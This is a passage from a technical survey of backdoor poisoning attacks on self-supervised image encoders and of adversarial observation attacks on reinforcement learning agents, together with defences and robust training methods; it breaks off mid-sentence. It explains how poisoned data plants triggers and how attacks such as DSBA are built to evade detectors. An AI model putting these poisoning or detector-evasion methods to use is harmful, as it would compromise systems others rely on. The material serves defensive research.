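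Chen and colleagues built an attack on this analysis, Noisy Alignment, which imitates BadEncoder using only poisoned data. Each poisoned picture combines an image of the target class with an unrelated image that contains the trigger, so random cropping often produces a positive pair with one crop from each. The encoder learns to ignore the unrelated content whenever the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues report that, with at most 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rates on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, were 1.2% to 45.9% higher than those of earlier poisoning attacks.

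### Why supervised defences miss these backdoors

Many defences for supervised learning rely on poisoned images standing out during training or in the finished network. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether they also stand out in contrastive learning. They trained ResNet-18 networks with each method and poisoned 1% of the data, mostly using images from the target class in both cases. Their main trigger, like CTRL's, changed the images' frequency content. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98% of triggered images with SimCLR, 89% with MoCo and 62% with BYOL. On ImageNet-100, it succeeded on 42% to 48%.

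In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs. A fixed trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a dog. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace because the network learned about both the trigger and the dog from each poisoned image.

The trained networks also differed in how they represented poisoned images. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class, found their nearest neighbours among a mixed set of clean and poisoned images, and counted how many were poisoned. In supervised networks, poisoned images were about as common among the neighbours as images of an unrelated class. These networks had learned to give poisoned and target-class images the same label without giving them similar representations. In a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100,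 about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class.

Contrastive backdoors seem to need this mixing. When Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger, the success rate in supervised training rose to about 100% and stayed there, but in contrastive training it rose and then fell sharply. With SimCLR and a visible patch, it reached 57%, then fell to 0.1% when they enlarged the patch further. A dominant trigger makes poisoned images resemble each other but leaves too little of the dog for the encoder to place them near other dogs.

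The table shows what this did to four supervised defences on CIFAR-10, with the frequency trigger.

| Defence | What it looks for | Supervised network | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Images whose loss falls unusually fast | Finds 92.8% of poisons | Finds 2.4% |
| SCAn | Two distinct groups within one class | Finds 63.0% of poisons | Finds 28.0% |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons that stay idle on clean images | Removing about 240 neurons ends the attack | Nearly all neurons have to go |
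| Neural Cleanse | A class that an unusually small trigger can reach | Score 1.47, alarm at 2 | Score 0.72 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside 1% of the training images in this test, so a random selection of that size would have found 1% of the poisoned images. SCAn wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction stays the same. It caught 1.1% of triggered images while flagging 1% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing.

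Not all of these failures come from contrastive learning. Neural Cleanse also missed the supervised backdoor in the table, because it searches for a small patch and the frequency trigger covers the whole image. With a patch trigger, it scored 4.57 on the supervised network and 1.09 on the contrastive one, so the training method does matter there. SCAn did much better on contrastive patches, finding 77% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, against 86% in the supervised case. Mixed representations make detection harder to a degree that depends on the trigger.

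Training a new classifier on clean data doesn't remove a backdoor from a poisoned encoder. Li and colleagues poisoned a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100, trained a classifier on top of it using CIFAR-10, and measured 53.3% accuracy on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. Most triggered images went to a single wrong class, although the attacker's original target class didn't exist in the new task.

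### Removing poisoned images before training

A developer who has the training data can try to filter it and retrain. PatchSearch, a 2023 method, clusters the training images by their representations, then cuts out suspicious patches and pastes them onto images from other clusters. A patch that moves most of those images into one cluster is probably a trigger. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the trigger is a visible patch, which CTRL's trigger is not.

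In a test by Chen and colleagues for DEFUSE, PatchSearch found only 23.1% of poisoned images, even against the patches of Saha and colleagues. Adding a classifier trained using 10,000 clean images raised this to 98.3%. A developer who scrapes the web because checking images is too expensive may not have 10,000 images known to be clean. The 98.3% is also hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that discarded every image would also find all the poisoned ones.

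Li and colleagues instead looked for dense clusters, because images with the trigger sit unusually close to each other, even though they lie among clean images of the target class. Removing the densest clusters from the CIFAR-10 training set eliminated 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded on 13.3% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 80.1%.

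A stricter setting caught 80.1% of the poisoned images and discarded only 0.4% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time because the filter had missed about 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate to 12.6% by also pruning the parts of the retrained network that could most amplify small changes, which requires the weights but no data. A slower clustering algorithm found 99.6% of the poisons with no false alarms, but took an hour and a half, compared with ten seconds for the fast one.

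It is unclear how widely density works as a signal. In the DEFUSE tests, a detector based on local density found 92% of triggered images with 92% precision on Carlini and Terzis's image–text attack. On Saha and colleagues' patches, both figures were 51.5%, close to guessing. These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose filter uses density differently and was tested on different encoders, triggers and images. But they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on density without knowing the attack.

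### Inspecting a finished encoder

Someone who downloads an encoder has no training data to filter. SSL-Cleanse (2024) adapts Neural Cleanse by using clusters of unlabelled images in place of classes. For each cluster, it searches for a small pattern that moves other images into the cluster when added to them. If one cluster's pattern is far smaller than the rest, the encoder probably has a backdoor, and the user can retrain it to ignore the pattern. The user needs the encoder's weights and some representative images.

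This approach depends on the trigger being a single compact pattern. DECREE also reconstructs triggers from an encoder, and its results vary widely between attacks. When Chen and colleagues used it to detect triggered images, it found 76.7% of those made by the Carlini and Terzis attack, with 97.4% precision, but only 0.1% of those made by BadEncoder.

### Checking an image against independent models

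Two methods from 2026 check whether a suspect encoder's representation fits the image, without examining the encoder's internals. If the encoder represents a picture of a panda as a banana, a model that doesn't share the backdoor should represent the picture differently.

DEFUSE makes this comparison by turning the representation back into a picture. The defender fine-tunes a public image generator to generate images from the suspect encoder's representations. A clean image of a panda should produce another panda, perhaps in a different pose, while a triggered one may produce a banana or nothing recognisable. A reference encoder, DINOv2, then compares the original with the regenerated picture, and the system flags the image if their similarity is below a threshold (0.1 by default). The defender needs query access to the suspect encoder, a trustworthy generator, a trustworthy reference encoder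 and a large collection of images. These images need not all be clean, since adding 30,000 poisoned images (about 3%) to the fine-tuning set did little harm.

The next table gives DEFUSE's results and the attacks' success rates before any defence. DRUPE is a version of BadEncoder that makes triggered representations harder to tell from clean ones, and BadCLIP attacks image–text encoders using adversarial noise as its trigger. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision, assuming that half the test images were triggered. The assumption is based on the precision of guessing, which was near 50%.

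| Attack | Success, no defence | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 51% | 85% | 20% |
| CTRL | 64% | 76% | 23% |
| BLTO | 87% | 87% | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 95% | 98% | 8% |
| BadEncoder | 84% | 93% | 17% |
| DRUPE | 100% | 80% | 14% |
| BadCLIP | 89% | 92% | 19% |

DEFUSE performed more consistently across attacks than the other detectors in the comparison, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 1% of a million images carried Saha and colleagues' trigger, DEFUSE would catch about 8,500 of the 10,000 triggered images but also flag about 198,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 24 would carry the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested the defences with 1% of the data infected, allowing each to discard at most a tenth of the images. Almost all the defences failed, but DEFUSE and the density detector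 reduced the success rate of the Carlini and Terzis attack to 10% or less.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares representations directly, without regenerating the image. Its name comes from the hypothesis that large encoders trained independently come to represent the world in similar ways. The defender runs each image through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, by default DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. Using clean images, without labels or poisoned examples, a small network learns to distinguish matched sets, where all the representations come from one image, from mismatched sets, where the suspect encoder's representation comes from a different image. It gives mismatched sets a high score, called the energy $E$. A second version of the network uses the trusted representations to repair the suspect one.

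Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained network,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \ge I(Z^s; Z^r)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the suspect's representations $Z^s$ and the trusted ones $Z^r$, a measure of how much either reveals about the other. They also show that if the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$. Here $\gamma$ is the gap the trained network achieves and $\kappa$ describes the spread of its scores.

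The second result gives only a weak guarantee if all we know is that scores lie between $a$ and $b$. The paper then sets $\kappa$ to $(b-a)/2$, and since $\gamma$ can't exceed $b-a$, the bound on each error rate can't fall below $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%. A useful bound requires scores that cluster much more tightly than their range alone guarantees. The proof also assumes that mismatches are drawn at random, but an attacker can choose a target that resembles the image.

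The experimental results are much stronger. Across seven attacks on a DINO encoder, repairing the representations reduced the average success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to suppress and still succeeded 18% of the time after repair. In a separate comparison of training methods, Chen and colleagues report a detection AUROC above 0.99 for Noisy Alignment and for the Carlini and Terzis attack. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. It covers all thresholds, so users can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold they choose.

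The defense depends on trusted reference encoders, which were themselves trained on enormous image collections and may also be backdoored. Chen and colleagues tested it with four references, some of them backdoored. When only one was backdoored, the attack succeeded 25.7% of the time if that reference was SigLIP2 and 0% of the time if it was any of the other three. When DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were both backdoored, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time.

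Someone with two trusted encoders may have little reason to use the suspect one. For ordinary photographs, they could build the classifier on DINOv2 and avoid the problem. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the trusted ones can't, such as analysing a specialised kind of medical scan. But the trusted encoders may then not check the image reliably, and the published tests on ImageNet don't cover that case.

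### Triggers designed to avoid detection

DSBA, an attack by Wang and colleagues, tampers with an encoder and is designed to remove the signs that detectors rely on. A generator network produces a different faint trigger for each image, so methods like SSL-Cleanse and DECREE have no shared pattern to reconstruct. The training objective also penalises visible changes to the image, as well as differences between triggered and clean images in the mean, variance and overall distribution of their representations. The last penalty works against detectors that look for outliers or dense clusters. Wang and colleagues evaluate DSBA against Neural Cleanse, DECREE, STRIP and a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, and they report that it withstands existing defences better than earlier attacks do.

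The evaluations of DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense didn't include DSBA. The closest evidence is that DEFUSE caught 80% of the triggered images from DRUPE, which also disguises the distribution of its representations. Results for DSBA may be similar. It can make a triggered panda's representation look like an ordinary banana's, but the picture still shows a panda, so a comparison with DINOv2 should reveal the mismatch.

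An attacker could respond by fooling DINOv2 as well. Chen and colleagues tried this against DEFUSE, using PGD to alter triggered images so that the regenerated picture seemed to match the original. DEFUSE's AUROC fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised it to 0.90, but the attack was not designed to account for that noise. DSBA trains a generator to satisfy several objectives, and the weights of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are public, so its designers could add agreement with those encoders as another.

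## How false observations defeat a reinforcement learning policy

A reinforcement learning agent trained on clean data can still fail if someone alters its observations while it acts. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed this by applying the fast gradient sign method, an attack designed for image classifiers, to agents that play Atari games from the screen. The method is a single step of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the whole permitted change at once.

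A game frame has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy ranked highest as the label, assuming that a well-trained policy usually ranks a good action first. The attack then makes that action less likely. A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack.

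"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested four games and three training algorithms: DQN and two policy gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's return by half or more. This change is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase it. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. Attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount don't have this limitation. In Pong, where the agent moves a paddle to return a ball, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

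The attacks also worked, though less well, when Huang and colleagues computed them on a different policy for the same game. They were even weaker if a different algorithm had trained that policy, but they still reduced the return significantly in most games. Kos (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

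### Choosing when to attack, and where to lead the agent

Attacking every frame wastes effort. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measured an attack by the reward it removes and designed one that waits for critical moments. It acts only when the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions is large:

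$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

Whenever $c(s)$ passes a threshold, the attack alters the frame so that the agent takes its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as attacking every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. Altering fewer frames also makes the attack harder to detect.

The gap $c(s)$ measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which can differ from how much the return depends on that action. A policy gradient agent may choose the better of two actions 99% of the time even if the other would yield almost the same return. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues computed the gap from Q-values, which estimate return directly.

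Their second attack lures the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. A video prediction model forecasts the frames that different action sequences would produce, and a planner picks a sequence that ends near the target state. The attacker alters the current frame to induce the first action, waits for the real next frame, and plans again. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call an attack myopic if it treats each step separately. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction. Without further interference, it will earn a return of 10 by going straight, 8 by turning right and 6 by turning left. A myopic attacker who knows these figures makes it turn left. But the right corridor runs beside a stairwell, and one more false observation there would send the robot down the stairs, for a return of −20. The left corridor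 has no such hazard. An attacker who plans ahead therefore makes the robot turn right, although that mistake alone does less harm.

### The adversary's own decision process

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this planning problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma)$, which adds $B$ to the components of an ordinary MDP. $R$ is the reward function and $p$ gives the transition probabilities. For each state $s$, $B(s)$ is the set of states that the adversary may show in its place. An adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one of these, so $\nu(s) \in B(s)$.

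At each step, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true $s$. In an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses the observation errors to harm a particular policy, whereas in a partially observed MDP they follow fixed probabilities.

If the policy is fixed, its value under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

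The equation uses the false state $\hat{s}$ only inside the policy and the true state $s$ everywhere else. The $\tilde{V}(s')$ on the right is also a value under attack, so the equation accounts for everything the adversary can do later. In the junction example, it would give the right-hand corridor a value of −20 instead of 8.

This is the equation of an ordinary MDP with a minimum in place of a maximum. The adversary's states are the true states, its actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent is part of the adversary's environment, so standard results for MDPs apply. A worst adversary exists and needs no randomness. For a small problem, one can find it by applying the equation repeatedly to an initial guess for $\tilde{V}$. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

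Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. Let $D$ be the largest change in action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, that any permitted false observation can cause in any state. Then the worst adversary lowers the value of a state by at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. A policy that hardly reacts to small changes in its input is therefore safe, which is the basis of several defences. But the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

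### Why no policy need be best everywhere

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state. An SA-MDP may have no such policy, as a two-state game shows. In state A, action $a$ earns 1 and action $b$ earns 0. In state B, the rewards are reversed. The episode ends after one action, and the adversary can make either state look like the other.

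Let $p$ be the probability that the policy plays $a$ when it observes A, and $q$ the probability that it plays $a$ when it observes B. In state A, the adversary shows whichever observation makes $a$ less likely, so the policy's expected reward is $\min(p, q)$. In state B, the adversary shows whichever observation makes $a$ more likely, so the expected reward is $1 - \max(p, q)$.

| Policy | $p$ | $q$ | Earns in A | Earns in B |
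|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always play $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy's earnings in the two states add up to $1 - |p - q|$, which is never more than 1. A policy that earns 1 in state A must therefore earn 0 in state B, where always playing $b$ earns 1, so no policy is best in both states. Because the sum is at most 1, the lower of the two earnings can't exceed 0.5. Only the coin flip reaches 0.5, and every deterministic policy earns 0 in at least one state, so the policy with the best worst case must be random.

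Zhang and colleagues proved both facts using a slightly larger example with three states and a discount factor of 0.99. In every state, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 without the attack and 0 under it. Choosing actions by coin flip is worth 50 in every state, with or without the attack. Always choosing the first action is worth 0 in one state and 100 in the other two.

A designer therefore has to decide which states matter most. If 90% of episodes start in state A, always playing $a$ earns 0.9 on average under attack, and no policy does better. If the starting state is unknown and the designer wants a guaranteed return, the coin flip is best, but it gives up half the return even without an attack. These results apply to policies that choose actions based only on the current observation. An agent that remembers earlier observations can sometimes do better.

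The examples contain no neural network, so the weakness can occur without a network overreacting to small changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the same point in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, with an agent that used a table instead of a network to cross a grid to a goal. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square made the agent fall into a trap repeatedly.

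In such cases, the fault is in the route the agent chooses. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, compare the problem to choosing between two bridges across a valley. A traveller who can see clearly takes the short, narrow bridge, but the longer, wider one is safer in fog. Making a network less sensitive to its input doesn't by itself make the agent choose the safer route.

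### The same robots under six attacks

Nobody can solve the adversary's equation exactly for large problems, but the adversary can learn by reinforcement. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained such adversaries with PPO and compared them with five other attacks on the same agents, which control robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agents observe short lists of numbers, such as joint positions and speeds, and earn reward mainly by moving the robots forward.

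The table shows the share of the return that each attack removed, averaged over 50 episodes. The column headings give the return without an attack. For each robot, all six attacks had the same bound. A loss above 100% means the return became negative.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Hopper (3,167) | Walker2d (4,472) | Ant (5,687) | HalfCheetah (7,117) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Control of the observations only | 34% | 33% | 7% | 23% |
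| Critic | Policy weights and the value network from training | 54% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| Maximal action difference | Policy weights | 55% | 36% | 69% | 74% |
| Snooping | No weights | 29% | 38% | 36% | 77% |
| Robust Sarsa | Policy weights and recorded episodes with rewards | 75% | 70% | 95% | 93% |
| Learned adversary | Many episodes with the agent and its rewards, but no weights | 80% | 76% | 115% | 109% |

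The critic attack did no better than random noise on two of the four robots, despite using the agent's weights. It relies on the critic, a network that estimates values during training. PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, $V(s)$, not of each action. Minimising $V(\hat{s})$ finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, but the agent is still in the original situation, where its action may be harmless.

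Maximal action difference changes the action as much as possible, without regard to value. This is effective when large changes in action are harmful, but some large changes can be harmless. The bound on damage shows only that small changes are safe.

In Robust Sarsa, the attacker trains a new Q-function for the fixed policy, with a penalty that stops small changes in the action from causing large changes in its estimate. The Q-function estimates an action's later consequences as if the policy will act undisturbed from then on, which is the same mistake made by the attacker who sends the robot left at the junction. A learned adversary is rewarded over whole episodes that it disturbs throughout, so it can learn to set up later attacks. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa left the robots with a small positive return, while the learned adversary made them move backwards.

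The comparison slightly favours the last two attacks, because Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for each and reported the lowest return. To train a learned adversary, an attacker doesn't need the agent's weights but does have to run the agent for many episodes and observe its rewards. That is easy for an evaluator with a simulator but much harder for an outsider attacking a robot already in use.

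Learning an attack becomes difficult when observations are images. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues read four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, so an adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. Sun and colleagues avoid this with an attack called PA-AD, which learns how to shift the agent's action probabilities instead of learning the pixel changes directly. Showing the agent $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$ affects its choice of action only by replacing the probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so it is much easier to learn which way to push those probabilities than which pixels to change.

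PA-AD has two components. The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which direction to push the action probabilities in each state. The actor, which needs no learning, then uses the policy's weights to find the permitted image that pushes them furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues proved that this method can in principle find a strongest attack, because at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the probabilities as far as the bound allows. The attacker has to know the weights but not the rules of the environment.

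Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks in their Atari and MuJoCo tests. They describe it as theoretically optimal, meaning that a perfect solution to its learning problem would be the most damaging possible adversary. Training finds only an approximate solution, so the worst-case return could be lower than the return measured under PA-AD or any other learned attack.

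### How weak attacks flattered early defences

An undefended agent can look robust if the attack is weak enough. In the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary PPO agent controlling Walker2d earned a return of 4,620 without attack, 4,589 under the critic attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under maximal action difference. Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 914, a weakness that a tester using only the other three attacks would have missed. Results can also vary considerably from one trained agent to another, as the Walker2d agent in the 2021 comparison lost far more of its return under the weaker attacks.

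Several early defences trained agents against weak attacks of this kind. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues retested one that had used the critic attack in training, and recorded each agent's lowest return under any of the six attacks. On Ant, the defended agent's return fell from 3,469 to −672. On Hopper and Walker2d, its return fell to 291 and 733, lower than the 636 and 1,086 of agents with no defence. In training, the defended agents had faced only false observations that did little harm.

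Results were similar in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. Early adversarial training had reportedly raised a DQN's score under attack from −21 to −5. But when Zhang and colleagues trained an agent the same way and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a bound of 1/255, it scored −21.

The defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, which trains the policy to react less to small changes, also proved weaker than it first seemed. On Ant, the defended agent earned 4,292 without attack and more under the critic attack, random noise and maximal action difference. Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 3,412, and the learned adversary of 2021 reduced it to 2,511. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the weakness of such early defences to a gap between theory and practice. Zhang and colleagues' SA-MDP assumes an adversary that plans for long-term reward, but in 2020 they had no practical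 way to build one, so they could not test their defence against it.

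## Training and certifying policies against false observations

A policy can fail under false observations because its network overreacts to small changes in the input, or because the agent has chosen a route where one mistake is disastrous. Smoothness penalties reduce this overreaction. Training against a learned adversary, or against an estimate of the worst case, can also teach the agent to take a safer route.

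### Penalising sensitivity to the observation

The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 limits the damage from false observations to a constant times $D$, the largest change they can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Their state-adversarial (SA) regularizer is a penalty, added to the usual training loss, that makes such changes smaller. A PPO policy for a robot outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, to which training adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The penalty is

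$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)$$

For each state $s$ the agent visits, this finds the permitted observation $\hat{s}$ that moves the mean action furthest, measured in units of the noise. The expression is the KL divergence between the two action distributions, and $D$ is at most the square root of half of that. For example, if one motor command can shift by 0.1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 0.02 and $D$ is at most 0.1. With $D$ at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on lost return is useless, so the theory justifies reducing $D$ but doesn't show that the reduction is large enough.

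Zhang and colleagues computed the inner maximum in two ways. The first, a gradient search with added noise, can miss the worst observation. The second, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simple upper and lower limits, which bound every output the network could give. For a DQN, the penalty grows when another action's estimated value comes close to exceeding the preferred action's under some permitted observation.

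The table shows Atari scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 1/255. The last column gives the share of actions proven by convex relaxation to stay the same under any permitted change to the observation.

| Game | Early adversarial training | SA penalty, gradient search | SA penalty, convex relaxation | Actions proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
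| Freeway | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

Convex relaxation protected the agents almost completely in these tests, though it somewhat lowered the Freeway score without an attack. The penalty also helped a simulated humanoid robot, whose return rose from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks. But these attacks did not include a learned adversary, and a heavier penalty does not make up for a policy that takes a risky route. In their 2021 tests on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that no penalty weight worked as well as training against a learned adversary, and the largest weight reduced the return without an attack to 1,436.

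Some changes of action do no harm, so penalising all of them wastes effort. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a method called RADIAL that penalises a possible change according to its cost. For a DQN, it computes a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ on each action's Q-value under any permitted observation. If the agent took action $a$, the penalty is

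$$\sum_y d_y \max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_y\right), \qquad d_y = \max\left(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\right)$$

Suppose action $a$ has a Q-value of 10 that an attack could move anywhere between 9 and 11. A second action has a Q-value of 9.8 and a range of 8.8 to 10.8. The ranges overlap by 1.8, and RADIAL adds a safety margin of half the difference in Q-value, which is 0.1 here. Switching would lose only 0.2 in value, so this action adds 0.2 × 1.9, or 0.38, to the penalty. A third action has a Q-value of 6 and a range of 4 to 8. No attack can make it overtake $a$, but the gap between their ranges is 1 short of the required margin of 2, so this action adds 4 × 1, or 4.

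This weighting compares actions with one another, so it requires a discrete set of actions. For PPO agents that output continuous motor commands, RADIAL instead minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues report that training their agents took between a tenth and a half of the computation of SA training, and that the agents withstood perturbations up to five times as large.

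They also proposed a test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which needs no attack algorithm. At each step, it works out which actions an attacker might be able to induce, makes the agent take the one its policy ranks lowest, and adds up the reward. The result can be too pessimistic, because the computed limits are loose and include actions no attacker could induce, or too optimistic, because taking the lowest-ranked action at each step may not lead to the lowest total reward.

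### Training against a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used their learned adversary as a training partner. They called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), and each round has four steps:

1. Run the agent while the current adversary alters its observations, and record what it saw, did and earned.
2. Update the agent by PPO to earn more, with the adversary fixed.
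3. Run the updated agent again, and record the true states, the alterations and the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.
4. Update the adversary by PPO, with the agent fixed.

The agent learns from the false observations rather than the true states. Zhang and colleagues found that giving it the true states during training led to worse results, because it won't have them once deployed.

An agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observed MDP, so earlier observations help it infer the true state. A policy with eight memory states earned close to the maximum reward in the small grid where a one-square error had repeatedly sent an agent into a trap. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their robots an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

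On Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, policies trained with ATLA but no memory earned a return of 33 under the strongest of six attacks. Memory raised it to 716, and adding the SA penalty as well raised it to 3,765. The penalty without ATLA gave 2,511, and memory without ATLA gave −513. The combination of all three was the most robust on all four robots. An adversary that must choose 111 numbers at every step may be too hard to train well, which would explain why ATLA depends so much on the penalty on Ant.

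PA-ATLA replaces this adversary with PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues that learns only which way to push the agent's actions. Both versions roughly double the number of steps the agent must take in its environment, because the adversary needs its own episodes.

An agent may also adapt to one particular adversary. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) show a two-legged Walker robot that learned to hop on one leg when trained with PA-ATLA. The robot earned a high return under attack, but they suspect it had partly overfitted to its attacker.

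### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust RL), avoids training an adversary by estimating directly what the strongest one could do. It first finds $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$, the set of actions that some permitted observation could make the agent take in state $s$. It then learns a second Q-function from the same experience as the ordinary one:

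$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a') \right]$$

In the earlier Q-learning example, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 5, so the ordinary target is 5.5. If an attacker could also induce an action worth 2, but not a third action worth −10, the worst-case target would be 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The third action doesn't count because no permitted observation would make the policy choose it.

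Because each worst-case value includes later attacks, an agent that uses the estimate can learn to avoid the stairwell. Convex relaxation is used to find the actions an attacker could induce, but it may include some the attacker can't, so an exact calculation would tend to be too low. A trained network only approximates that calculation. WocaR trains the policy to choose actions with high values on both Q-functions and penalizes a lack of smoothness more heavily where the choice of action matters most. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the samples and half the running time.

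### Using the agent's own values to build the adversary

ATLA's adversary has to learn from fresh episodes because every update to the agent changes the policy the adversary attacks. ATLA therefore can't use the method that lets off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) train with far fewer steps in the environment, which is to reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the agent.

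Nakanishi and colleagues removed the need for a separate adversary by what they call symmetric policy evaluation. The adversary earns exactly what the agent loses, so its values are the agent's values with the sign reversed. If $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's Q-function under attack, showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ is worth

$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\hat{s}) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

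to the adversary. A stored transition shows what followed action $a$ in state $s$, whichever observation prompted the action, so it remains useful after both sides have changed.

Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), also makes the adversary less extreme. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the adversary shows $\hat{s}$ with probability

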